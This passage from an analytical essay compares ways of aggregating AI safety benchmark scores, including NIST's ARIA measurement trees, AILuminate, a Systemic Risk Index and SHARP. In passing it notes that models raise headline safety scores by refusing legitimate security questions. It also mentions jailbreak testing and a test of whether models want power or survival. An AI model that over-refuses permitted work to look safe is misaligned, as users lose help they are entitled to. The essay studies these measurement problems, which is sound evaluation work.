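The geometric mean multiplies the three rates and takes the cube root. It penalises uneven results, which is why people sometimes recommend it, but only on a scale where higher is better. Applied to safe rates, it puts G slightly behind F. Applied to failure rates, it rewards G's unevenness, and a failure rate of zero on one harm makes the score zero whatever the others are. It also breaks subadditivity, because a system with only privacy failures and a system with only financial failures each score 0, but a product that combines them has a positive score.

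An apparent advantage of the geometric mean of failure rates is that the ranking of systems doesn't depend on the units, because changing the unit of one harm multiplies every system's score by the same factor. But the formula treats halving the rate of deaths as exactly cancelling a doubling in the rate of rude replies. This is also an exchange rate between harms, and it is less defensible than one most evaluators would choose deliberately.

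The maximum allows no offsetting, but it ignores every harm except the worst, so a system that fails in 28% of cases on all three harms would score the same as G. It also needs a common unit to identify the worst harm.

A union-of-failures formula counts a case as failed if any kind of harm occurs in it, so good behaviour on privacy cannot cancel a financial failure in the same case. Across cases, though, a low rate of one kind of failure can still offset a high rate of another. If the three kinds of failure never coincide, the share of failed cases is the sum of their rates, which is 30% for both systems. If they overlap as much as possible, the shares are 10% and 28%. If they are independent, the formula ranks systems the same way as the geometric mean of safe rates, because the share of cases without any failure is the product of the safe rates. The formula also counts a case with a death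 the same as a case with a leaked email address.

### Adding harms before or after measuring risk

An evaluator can add up the harms within each case and then measure the risk of the total, or measure the risk of each harm and then add up the results. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, give axioms that lead to the first method. They represent an economy as a table with a row for each firm, a column for each scenario and a loss in each cell. For a safety score, the rows can be kinds of harm and the columns can be cases.

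Most of the paper's axioms resemble those for a single loss. It introduces two new ones, a second convexity condition and preference consistency, and only preference consistency has no single-loss counterpart. Under preference consistency, the regulator compares two columns of losses by the score each would get if it occurred in every scenario. If one economy's column is at least as bad as another's in each scenario, its overall score must be at least as high.

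Chen and colleagues prove that every measure $\rho$ satisfying their axioms has the form

$$\rho(X) = \rho_0\big(\Lambda(X_1), \ldots, \Lambda(X_n)\big)$$

where $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ are the columns, $\Lambda$ combines the losses within one column, and $\rho_0$ is a risk measure for a single loss. The main steps are:

1. Let $\Lambda(x)$ be the score of an economy that has the column $x$ in every scenario.
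2. If two economies have the same value of $\Lambda$ in each scenario, each is at least as bad as the other, so preference consistency gives them the same score.
3. The score therefore depends only on the values of $\Lambda$, and $\rho_0$ is the rule that turns those values into the score.

The choice of $\Lambda$ determines which outcomes can offset each other. A plain sum lets one firm's profit cancel another's loss, while a sum of losses alone does not. Moallemi told Columbia Business School that a regulator should not net gains against losses, because it cannot take money from profitable firms to rescue failing ones. The same argument applies to a safety score that subtracts benefits from harms, because good medical advice to one user does not compensate another whose records leak.

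Neither sum depends on whether one firm bears a large loss or many firms share it. A regulator who cares about the difference can choose another $\Lambda$. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which a firm that cannot pay its debts passes part of its loss on to its creditors. An evaluator could use a similar function for an agent whose leaked password leads to a theft.

Almen and Dentcheva study the opposite order, in which each unit's risk is measured first and the results are then combined. They show that the combined measure keeps monotonicity, convexity, positive homogeneity and a version of translation invariance if its components have them. A weighted average or the maximum of separate expected shortfall (ES) figures is therefore coherent in their sense.

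But a sum of separate ES figures violates preference consistency. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. One product causes a privacy loss of 1 in the first case and a financial loss of 1 in the second, while another causes a privacy loss of 1 in both. ES at 50% is the loss in the worse of the two cases. Both products have a total loss of 1 in each case, so adding the losses before calculating ES gives both a score of 1. Calculating ES for each kind of loss and then adding gives $1 + 1 = 2$ for the first product and $1 + 0 = 1$ for the second. If the risk measure is the mean, the order makes no difference.

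Preference consistency is less convincing if the harms fall on different people. Suppose that privacy losses fall on customers and financial losses on suppliers. The first product burdens each group half the time, and the second always burdens customers. An evaluator may consider the second less fair, but preference consistency requires equal scores if a certain privacy loss is as bad as a certain financial loss. Scoring each product by the larger of the two groups' mean losses would reflect the unfairness, because the first product would score 0.5 and the second 1.

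The order can also change which system looks safer. In system H, a privacy failure and a financial failure each cause a loss of 100 in 4% of cases and always occur together. In system J, each causes the same loss in 4.5% of cases, and the two occur independently.

| ES at 95% | System H | System J |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harms within each case, then measure | 160 | 104 |
| Measure each harm, then add | 160 | 180 |

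J fails more often, but its failures rarely coincide. Only the first order takes this into account.

Because ES is subadditive, the second row of the table is an upper limit for the first. Monotonicity gives a lower limit, because the total is at least as large as each harm on its own. Separate tests therefore put ES between 80 and 160 for H and between 90 and 180 for J, so they do not settle which is safer. The upper limit can fail for value at risk (VaR), as it did for the two failure channels considered earlier.

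Adding first requires observing all the harms in the same cases. Safety teams often test different harms on different prompts, in which case they can only measure first. Almen and Dentcheva recommend measuring first where units cannot share confidential information, a restriction that may apply to tests for weapons knowledge. An evaluator in this position can still publish the range.

If joint results are available, a single total can be divided into the contributions of its parts. Chen and colleagues show how to divide the total among firms so that no group's share exceeds the group's risk on its own. With ES, a harm's share is its average loss in the worst 5% of cases for the total. Each of J's two harms contributes about 52, while each has an ES of 90 when measured separately.

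### Requirements for a test suite

The tests in a suite partly reflect what its makers had time to write, so a score should not depend on features of the suite that are unrelated to the system being tested.

Duplicating a test should not change the score. If a system fails 10% of privacy tests and 2% of financial tests, its average is 6%. Entering the privacy test a second time raises the average to 7.3%, and entering the financial test twice lowers it to 4.7%. A developer can therefore improve an average by adding tests that its system passes. The maximum and the union of failures don't change when someone adds an exact copy. An average can also meet this requirement if the evaluator weights harms or situations instead of tests, so that a test and its copy share one weight. Near-copies are harder to handle, because someone has to judge whether two tests measure the same thing.

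Adding a rival model should also not reorder two others. Mean win rates can violate this requirement. A model's win rate on a test is the share of other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over all tests, with higher being better. In this example, the percentages for tests are failure rates:

| | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Mean win rate without N | Mean win rate with N |
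|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 1% | 3% | 60% | 60% |
| Model M | 2% | 1% | 40% | 70% |
| Model N | 5% | 2% | | 20% |

Adding model N moves M ahead of K, although neither M nor K has changed. N scores between M and K on the last two tests, so M's lead there counts for more. If M's developer also made N, submitting it would have been an easy way to overtake K. Scores based on a system's own failure rates avoid this problem, unless an evaluator rescales them by the average or spread of the other systems' rates. A win rate also can't be used to estimate harm, since a model can beat every rival and still be dangerous.

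More testing should not by itself make a system look worse. Suppose an evaluator puts each test item to a system under several conditions, such as different wordings or languages, and records a failure if the system fails under any of them. With an independent 5% chance of failure per condition, the share of failed items is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 23% for 5 conditions and 64% for 20. The system is the same in both cases. Under this rule, a developer who tests thoroughly will publish a worse score than one who does the minimum.

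Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula for the chance that an agent takes at least one harmful action in $T$ steps, which is appropriate because $T$ describes how long the agent works without review. The 64% figure would also be appropriate for an attacker who makes 20 attempts. The formula misleads only when $n$ reflects the tester's effort and the reader mistakes the result for a property of the system. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting failures per attempt, or by fixing the number of attempts in advance and stating it with the score.

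Failures are not always independent, though. If the same 5% of items fail under every condition, the recorded rate stays at 5% however many conditions there are. If one wording breaks the safeguards every time, finding it reveals a real weakness and should raise the risk estimate.

Even without repeated attempts, chance also inflates the maximum. If a system's true failure rate is 5% in each of 20 categories and each category has 100 independent prompts, the highest observed rate will average about 9.4%. The maximum reflects chance more as an evaluator adds categories or uses smaller samples.

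### Measurement trees and the ARIA pilot

Some researchers prefer not to reduce the results to one number. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes measurement trees. The leaves of a tree are individual results, such as one answer to a questionnaire. Each node above them summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, such as a mean or a maximum, and the root summarises everything. Readers can trace a bad score from the root down to its cause.

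Greenberg and colleagues compare trees that have the same shape and the same summary rules. One tree ranks at or below another if its score is at or below the other's at every node. They prove that this relation is a partial ordering, so it is consistent but may leave two trees unranked. If system F has the lower score at one node and system G has the lower score at another, neither system ranks ahead.

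Most pairs of systems will probably be unranked. If ten independent results are each equally likely to favour either of two systems, the chance that all ten favour the same one is 1 in 512. Real results are usually correlated, which makes agreement more likely, but real trees have far more than ten leaves.

Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with HELM, a large benchmark for language models, whose tree uses mean win rates for several of its summaries. Their definition requires each summary to use only the results below its node, but a win rate also depends on other models. It therefore fits the definition only if the evaluator fixes the set of those models in advance.

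NIST tried out measurement trees in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios: discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals and planning travel. Withholding the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Each scenario had three levels of testing. Model testing used scripted prompts, red teaming had people try to break the application's rules, and field testing had people use it for ordinary tasks.

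The programme's measure is the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). In the pilot, it combined annotators' judgements with users' answers on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that the index is a tree partly to prevent "compensatory effects", in which strengths in one area hide weaknesses in another.

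The pilot trees achieve this only in part. Their top score is the maximum of the three testing levels, but the levels below mostly use averages. In NIST (2025), the travel planner has a top score of 2.88 and a field testing score of 2.36, although annotators' ratings for superfluous information in field testing came to 7.41. That rating appears in the full tree, but a reader who looks only at the top score would miss it.

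Using a tree to group results also limits how much the number of questions affects the score. In red teaming, the travel planner averaged 3.52 on eight items rated by annotators and 2.24 on two questions answered by users. The tree weights the two groups equally, giving a combined score of 2.88. A plain average of all ten items would be about 3.26, and each additional annotation item would further reduce the influence of the users' opinions. Equal weighting is a choice, and NIST plans to explore other weights.

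The meal planner illustrates a drawback of taking the maximum. It scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its maximum is 6.30 and its average is 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high ratings in model testing came from small samples, so the maximum may be the least reliable of the three results.

The pilot does not rank the applications, because each published tree covers a different application on a different task and the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. These trees also cover only one kind of risk, whether the application is valid and reliable, so their top score combines methods of testing rather than kinds of harm. The pilot provides no evidence yet on whether trees help people weigh privacy against safety, though the design document describes ten planned dimensions with variable weights. NIST has continued to develop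 the approach and in September 2026 published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### Sets of acceptable safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee avoid exchange rates by setting a separate limit for each harm. A deployment is acceptable if the ES of every harm is within its limit and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe is below a fixed tolerance. Their set-valued measure consists of all combinations of safeguards that meet these conditions. In a company, the treasury might set the financial limit and the head of information security might set the limit for data.

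An illustrative simulation varies two safeguards, human review and the ability to reverse an agent's actions. About 53% of the combinations considered are acceptable, falling to 38% if the attacker is one and a half times as strong. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility is enough, because some payments cannot be undone. The set of acceptable combinations shows this minimum directly, while a score for one configuration would show only that the configuration fails.

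Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that a single number cannot represent an absolute limit, because it turns the limit into a finite penalty that enough good results elsewhere could offset. This is true of weighted sums but not of every formula. An evaluator can divide each harm's ES by its limit and publish the largest ratio. Suppose the ratios are 0.8 for financial loss, 1.2 for data exposure and 0.5 for breaches of regulations. Their average is 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the largest is 1.2, so the deployment fails. Nagaraj and Lee themselves report harm as a multiple of its limit in one of their stress tests.

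The largest ratio is a practical score because it needs only separate tests and allows no offsetting. The ratio is also coherent in the sense of Almen and Dentcheva if the evaluator expresses every loss as a multiple of its limit. The limits determine its weights. For example, with limits of 2,500 dollars and 2.5 units of data exposure, 1,000 dollars counts as much as one unit. Setting the limits therefore still requires value judgements, but people can discuss them one harm at a time. Unlike the ratio, the set also shows which safeguards would make a failing system acceptable.

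### The need for a verdict

A critic of trees and sets can reply that a developer must either release a system or hold it back, and that a customer must choose one product. If a report leaves two systems unranked, its readers have to do the weighing themselves, and they may do it carelessly or without saying how. Even the proponents of these methods offer ways to reach a single answer. Nagaraj and Lee select the cheapest acceptable combination of safeguards from their set. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST calls a single number "often insufficient" but adds that evaluators can zoom out to a high-level score.

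Decisions involve weights even when nobody writes them down. Suppose a developer replaces a model that fails 4% of privacy tests and 1% of financial tests with one that fails 2% of each. If the developer based the choice on these results alone, it judged a percentage point of financial failures to be at most twice as bad as a percentage point of privacy failures.

But a single verdict does not require a single score with fixed exchange rates. Limits for each harm are enough to decide whether to release one system. To choose between two systems that both meet the limits, the decision-maker also needs weights or another criterion, such as cost. The right weights may differ between users. A hospital has reason to give privacy more weight than a video game maker does, and both can apply their own weights to the same tree. According to GovCIO Media & Research, NIST expects future versions of ARIA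 to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance.

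## Published scores computed on fixed test sets

Three published scores, AILuminate, the Systemic Risk Index and SHARP, each put the same prompts to every system and compute a single number or grade from the answers. Supporters of trees and sets hesitate to give users a single result like this. The three scores differ in what they count as a loss, how they weight it and which risk measure they apply, and these differences show how much the axioms matter in practice.

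### AILuminate

MLCommons is a nonprofit association that runs benchmarks for the AI industry. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0 of its safety test. The official test has 12,000 secret prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
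- nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy;
- hazards that depend on context: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some are direct requests, and others use simple tricks such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but none imitates an expert attacker. The system answers each prompt once, and a group of language models marks the answer as violating or not. The score is the percentage of violating answers, so lower is safer.

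This percentage is a mean loss in which each violation counts as 1. It satisfies the four coherence axioms, but only for losses that ignore severity. A system that gives violating responses to 12% of the specialised advice prompts and to no others scores 1%, the same as a system that gives them only to 12% of the weapons prompts.

#### Grades and the reference system

MLCommons converts the percentage into one of five grades. Four of them depend on the ratio between the system's violation rate and that of a reference system:

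| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate to the violation rate of the second-best system with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. That system's quality and release date therefore affect every system's grade.

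If a developer cuts a system's violation rate from 1.4% to 1.2% while the reference rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the system's grade drops from Good to Fair even though the system is safer. The grades therefore satisfy monotonicity only while the reference rate stays the same. They still meet the weaker requirement that adding a new system should not change the order of two others, because MLCommons divides every system's rate by the same reference rate.

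The published results suggest that one release could make this much difference. The English edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, as Very Good, which means its violation rate is at most half that of the second-best small open system, which sets the reference rate. If another developer released a small open model as safe as Gemma, the reference rate would fall by at least half, and the current reference system would drop from Good to Fair or Poor.

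Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise as small open systems improve. This suits a customer choosing among current products, but it suits a regulator less well because a limit of "Good or better" permits a different violation rate each time the reference changes.

The reference can also make the overall grade inconsistent with the grades for individual hazards. MLCommons picks the higher of the two reference rates separately for each hazard and for the overall grade. Suppose there are only two hazards. One reference system violates on 1% of prompts for the first hazard and 3% for the second, and the other violates on 3% for the first and 1% for the second. The reference rate is then 3% for each hazard but 2% overall. A system that violates on 4% of prompts for both hazards has a ratio of 1.33 on each and 2 overall, so it is Good on every hazard but Fair overall. A system cannot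 be Fair on every hazard and Good overall, because the overall reference rate is never higher than the average of the hazard rates.

#### Errors in the marking

The marking models rarely pass a violating answer as safe, but they fairly often flag a safe answer as violating. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these false alarms have much less effect on the grades, because the reference systems' rates have the same bias. The bias would cancel in a ratio if it multiplied every rate by the same factor, but when violations are rare, false alarms add roughly the same amount to every rate, which does not cancel.

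False alarms move the ratio of each system's violation rate to the reference system's closer to 1. For example, suppose the models flag 1% of safe answers and never miss a violation. If the reference system's true violation rate is 1%, its measured rate is about 2%. A system with a true rate of 0.2% has a measured rate of about 1.2%, so its ratio is 0.6 instead of 0.2 and its grade is Good instead of Very Good. A system with a true rate of 4% has a measured ratio of about 2.5 instead of 4, so its grade is Fair instead of Poor.

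Errors by the models that judge the answers have a larger effect on the top grade, Excellent, which uses an absolute limit. If those models flag more than one safe answer in 1,000, even a system that never gives an unsafe answer would probably miss that grade.

#### Results and later versions

The English edition grades 15 systems, most of which newer models have since replaced. None is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. Violation rates among the eight Good systems could differ by up to a factor of three, while a Good system and a Fair one could have nearly the same rate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error for one system can span several grades. Mistral Large is Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output, so a grade applies to the whole product, not just the model.

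In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B falls to Good, and Mistral Large with the filter rises to Very Good. The grades alone are not enough to tell whether these systems behave differently in French or whether the reference changed. The French edition lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for the test but have no grade because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. If providers who expect a bad grade are more likely to refuse, the graded systems will look safer than the market as a whole.

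MLCommons has extended the test without changing the grading scale. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* refers to a version 1.1, but in mid-2026 the organization still described the safety test as version 1.0, with results in English and French. It has also published a draft jailbreak test, which compares a system's safety under attack with its ordinary result. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system was Excellent and three were Very Good, but does not name them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), safety fell under attack for every model tested. A grade of Good therefore describes a system's safety with the unskilled users in the original prompts and probably overstates its safety against skilled ones.

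### The Systemic Risk Index

EuroSafeAI published its Systemic Risk Index in September 2026. Unlike AILuminate, the index includes numerical scores from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest), and its letter grades do not depend on other systems. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) reports tests of 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks. It sorts the benchmarks into the four systemic risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

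Models may have seen public test items during training, so Emmerson and colleagues exclude the original wording from the score and vary each item in five ways. They change its wording, its level of formality or its framing, ask the model to reconsider its answer, or build a longer scenario around the request, with a job description for the model and invented documents. No model's mean score on the first four variations differs from its score on the original items by more than 3.5 points, so there is little sign that models had memorised the exact wording. The scenarios separate the models more, raising Claude Sonnet 5's score from 85.8 to 90.7 and lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 72.1 to 51.5.

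#### Average and worst case

The index has two views. The average view gives the scenario half the weight and the other four variations the other half. The worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item across all the variations, then averages these over the items. Switching to the worst case lowers the models' scores by between 14.8 and 36.6 points. Three models that look identical on average differ widely in this view:

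| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

If the loss is 100 minus the score, the worst-case view is a coherent risk measure. It equals the highest mean loss across all ways of choosing one variation for each item. This represents an attacker who can rephrase every request but cannot choose which requests to make.

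The worst-case view still averages over items, so its name is easy to misread. A model that gives a dangerous answer to 1% of items, whatever the wording, and handles the rest perfectly would score 99 in both views. A model that fails on one of the four rewordings of every item, but never in the scenario, would score 87.5 on average and 0 in the worst case. The worst-case view detects sensitivity to wording, whereas ES across items would detect a small group of items on which the model fails badly. Adding variations can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, as with any rule that counts the worst of several attempts.

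The worst-case score is also more sensitive to faulty rewrites. In a blind audit of 96 rewritten items, a human judged that 83% still tested the original harm. If a rewrite accidentally makes a request more provocative, averaging dilutes the error, but the worst-case score may reflect only that error.

#### The headline score

The dashboard combines the models of each provider and opens with a headline score in the worst-case view. This headline is the plain mean of the four category scores. For Anthropic, the categories average $(85.7 + 73.3 + 75.4 + 59.8)/4 = 73.55$, and the published headline is 73.5. The same calculation reproduces the headlines of all nine providers to within rounding. (The scores in the separate table of models come from a slightly different aggregation. Alibaba has only one model in the index, with a score of 49.3 there and 48.3 on the dashboard.)

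Ranking providers by their weakest category instead of the plain mean reverses two pairs:

| Provider | Headline | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 59.6 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 39.1 |

Harmful manipulation is the weakest category for all four providers, and for seven of the nine providers overall. Ranking by the weakest category is therefore almost the same as ranking by manipulation, and may reflect how hard the manipulation tests are more than how safe the providers are. Manipulation also had the smallest share of rewritten items that still tested the original harm, at two thirds, so the worst result may be the least reliable one, as in the pilot of the Contextual Robustness Index.

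The plain mean gives individual tests very different weights. Each category score is the mean of the graded tests in that category. Loss of control has only one graded test, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival, and that test makes up a quarter of the headline score. Harmful manipulation has eleven, so each counts for about 2.3%. If all 17 graded tests had equal weight, Z.ai would be ahead of xAI, by 53.1 to 50.6, and Google would stay narrowly ahead of Alibaba. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, also found that the ranking of ten models changed with the choice of weights.

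The headline score leaves out a test of legitimate security questions, which models fail by refusing to help. Mistral scores 98.8 on this test and Anthropic 54.6, and the order of providers is almost exactly the reverse of the headline order. A provider can therefore improve its headline score by making its models refuse more, and readers will see the effect on legitimate questions only if they open the separate result.

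#### Adjusting for capability

A capable model can do more damage than a weak one when it misbehaves. Users of the dashboard can take this into account by moving a slider that sets the weight $w$ in the formula

$$\text{score} = s^{1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

where $s$ is the safety score and $c$ is the model's capability on a general index published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The headline scores above use $w = 0$, which ignores capability.

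At equal weights ($w = 0.5$), a model with safety 90 and capability 60 scores $\sqrt{90 \times 40} = 60$, and a model with safety 60 and capability 40 also scores $\sqrt{60 \times 60} = 60$. The second model loses four times as many safety points (40 rather than 10), but its lower capability fully offsets the difference.

If the purpose is to combine the likelihood of misbehaviour with its severity, it would be more natural to multiply them. Treating $100-s$ as a failure rate and capability as a rough measure of damage gives $10\% \times 60 = 6$ for the first model and $40\% \times 40 = 16$ for the second. General capability is a crude measure of the ability to do harm, but the product at least gives zero risk to a model that never fails. The slider formula does not, since it gives a model with perfect safety a score of about 63 at capability 60 and 0 at capability 100.

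The formula breaks three of the coherence axioms when risk is defined as 100 minus the score, again at equal weights. For a model with capability 60, a safety loss of 0 gives a risk of 37, a loss of 10 gives 40 and a loss of 20 gives 43. Positive homogeneity fails because doubling the loss from 10 to 20 does not double the risk, and translation invariance fails because adding 10 to the loss adds only 3 to the risk. Subadditivity fails for a model with capability 0, where a loss of 50 gives a risk of 29 but two such losses together give a risk of 100, more than twice as much.

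The slider is still useful for showing users how much a ranking depends on an assumption about capability, but the result at any one setting is harder to defend as a measure of risk.

#### What users understood

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood what the score represents, and 20 gave a 4 or 5 for understanding whether higher is better. Only 10 gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score is not enough to call an organisation safe.

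The sample was a small, non-random group of volunteers, and the questionnaire measured how well they thought they understood the score, not whether they were right. Even so, about half of them were not confident about the score's limits, although the dashboard shows its benchmarks, settings and limitations more openly than most leaderboards. Readers would probably understand a score less well if the developer published it without that information.

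### SHARP

SHARP, from January 2026, is the only one of the three that applies a tail measure to the results. As mentioned earlier, Abhishek and colleagues put 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models. Three language models judged each answer for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (whether its factual claims are sound). The result is a harm rating between 0 and 1 on each of these four dimensions, $h_1$ to $h_4$. The loss for one answer, which Abhishek and colleagues call cumulative log-risk, is

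$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log(1-h_i)$$

The main score is the ES of this loss at 95%, which averages the loss over about 45 answers per model. A lower score indicates a safer model. Abhishek and colleagues also report the ES of a bounded version of the same loss, $H = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)(1-h_4)$, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Mean of $L$ | ES of $L$ | ES of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
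| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

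#### How much the tail adds

In Abhishek and colleagues' results, the eleven models rank in the same order by the mean of $L$ as by its ES, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the adjacent pair compared earlier. These results give little support to their argument that averages hide large differences in the tail.

They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but the table contains no such pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 2.2 times the ES of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also 2.8 times the mean. Among the other ten models, those adjacent in the ranking by mean differ in ES by at most a third.

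They also write that ES separates the models much more than the mean does. This is true in absolute terms, where ES ranges over 6.7 units and the mean over 2.0. But ES is larger than the mean for every model, and in relative terms the mean separates them more. The riskiest model has 13.6 times the mean of the safest and 5.0 times its ES.

The mean and ES both rank GPT-oss-120b seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth, although an appendix presents the pair as a "decision flip", which the two measures would rank differently. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their ES runs from −0.23 to 1.25. This includes zero, so the test does not establish which model has the heavier tail.

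Abhishek and colleagues recommend excluding models whose ES exceeds some limit. In this sample, a limit on ES nearly always admits the same models as some limit on the mean. The exception is an ES limit between 3.50 and 3.78, which admits Gemini 1.5 Pro and excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Tail measures may still be useful for safety despite this result. On these prompts, models that are worse on average are also worse in the tail, so the two measures mostly give similar results. They would differ on a model like model B in the earlier examples, which is almost always harmless and occasionally catastrophic. Abhishek and colleagues took one answer per model for each of 901 prompts, which is a poor way to find such a model.

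#### The effect of the scale

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower ES than Qwen3 on the logarithmic scale (3.868 against 3.895) but a higher one on the bounded scale (0.971 against 0.967). Both scales use the same answers and judges' ratings. The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so raising $H$ from 0.98 to 0.9996 doubles $L$ from 3.9 to 7.8. A model with a few near-maximal ratings therefore looks worse on the logarithmic scale. The choice of scale also affects rankings by mean. DeepSeek Chat has a lower mean than Mistral Large on the logarithmic scale (1.296 against 1.322) but a higher one on the bounded scale (0.434 against 0.413).

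Both differences are small, and the ES values of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 are statistically indistinguishable. But the reversals are an example of the severity-scale problem. Abhishek and colleagues say that only the order of their ratings is meaningful, so neither scale is more correct.

The logarithmic scale also needs an arbitrary constant. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Abhishek and colleagues add one millionth to each term before taking its logarithm. One dimension rated exactly 1 therefore adds 13.8 to the loss, but it would add 6.9 if the constant were one thousandth. If the loss on one of Qwen3's 45 worst answers rose from a typical 3.9 to 13.8, Qwen3's ES would rise by about 0.22, roughly eight times the gap between its ES and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

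#### Overlapping dimensions

Adding the four logarithmic terms treats the dimensions as separate sources of harm, but they overlap. For example, a racist answer is likely to get a high rating for bias, fairness and ethics at once. The average correlation between dimensions across prompts ranges from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the model. An answer rated 0.5 on one dimension has a loss of 0.69, while one rated 0.5 on all four has a loss of 2.77, even if the judges are reacting to a single flaw.

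Abhishek and colleagues reply that the correlations are much lower, between 0.01 and 0.48, among the worst 5% of prompts, which determine ES. But they selected these prompts by total loss, and this alone lowers the correlations, because among answers with similar totals, a higher rating on one dimension has to go with a lower rating on another. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the dimensions are separate.

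Measuring all four dimensions on the same answers still shows what makes up the tail. Bias accounts for 44% of the ES of Llama 3.3 70B, while epistemic reliability is the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%. A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to fix, even without trusting the total.

#### Stability of the ranking

The ranking is more stable than the individual scores. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times and could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models by ES. Changing the ES level from 95% to 90% or 97.5% changes the order of one pair. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the models scored, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the best score. Removing either judge changes the order of only three pairs, so self-preference probably doesn't explain most of the ranking. But removing one judge can't reveal a bias that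 all three share, and the study has no human ratings to compare with the judges' scores.

### What a fixed test can show

All three designs support a comparison of the form "system F did worse than system G on these prompts, with these judges". Every system faces the same prompts, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and an evaluator can resample the prompts to see whether a gap in scores is larger than chance would explain.

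A comparison of models on one test may not carry over to another. AILuminate gives Llama 3.1 405B a Good, the same grade as GPT-4o and one grade above the unfiltered Mistral Large. SHARP gives it the highest ES of all eleven models, nearly twice that of GPT-4o and well above that of Mistral Large. The reversal is not surprising, since AILuminate mostly tests whether a system helps with dangerous requests and SHARP tests how it handles social questions. The two tests may also have used different versions of Mistral Large. Within SHARP, the choice of prompt explains 26% of the variation in loss and the choice of model only 14%, so a different selection of prompts could change the scores considerably.

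None of the three scores estimates how much harm a system does in use. Ghosh and colleagues state that their hazard categories were "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm", and Abhishek and colleagues and Emmerson and colleagues give similar warnings about their scores. None of the designs includes a model of exposure. Contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts, with the same number for each hazard, and according to an appendix, MLCommons did not collect prompts from deployed systems.

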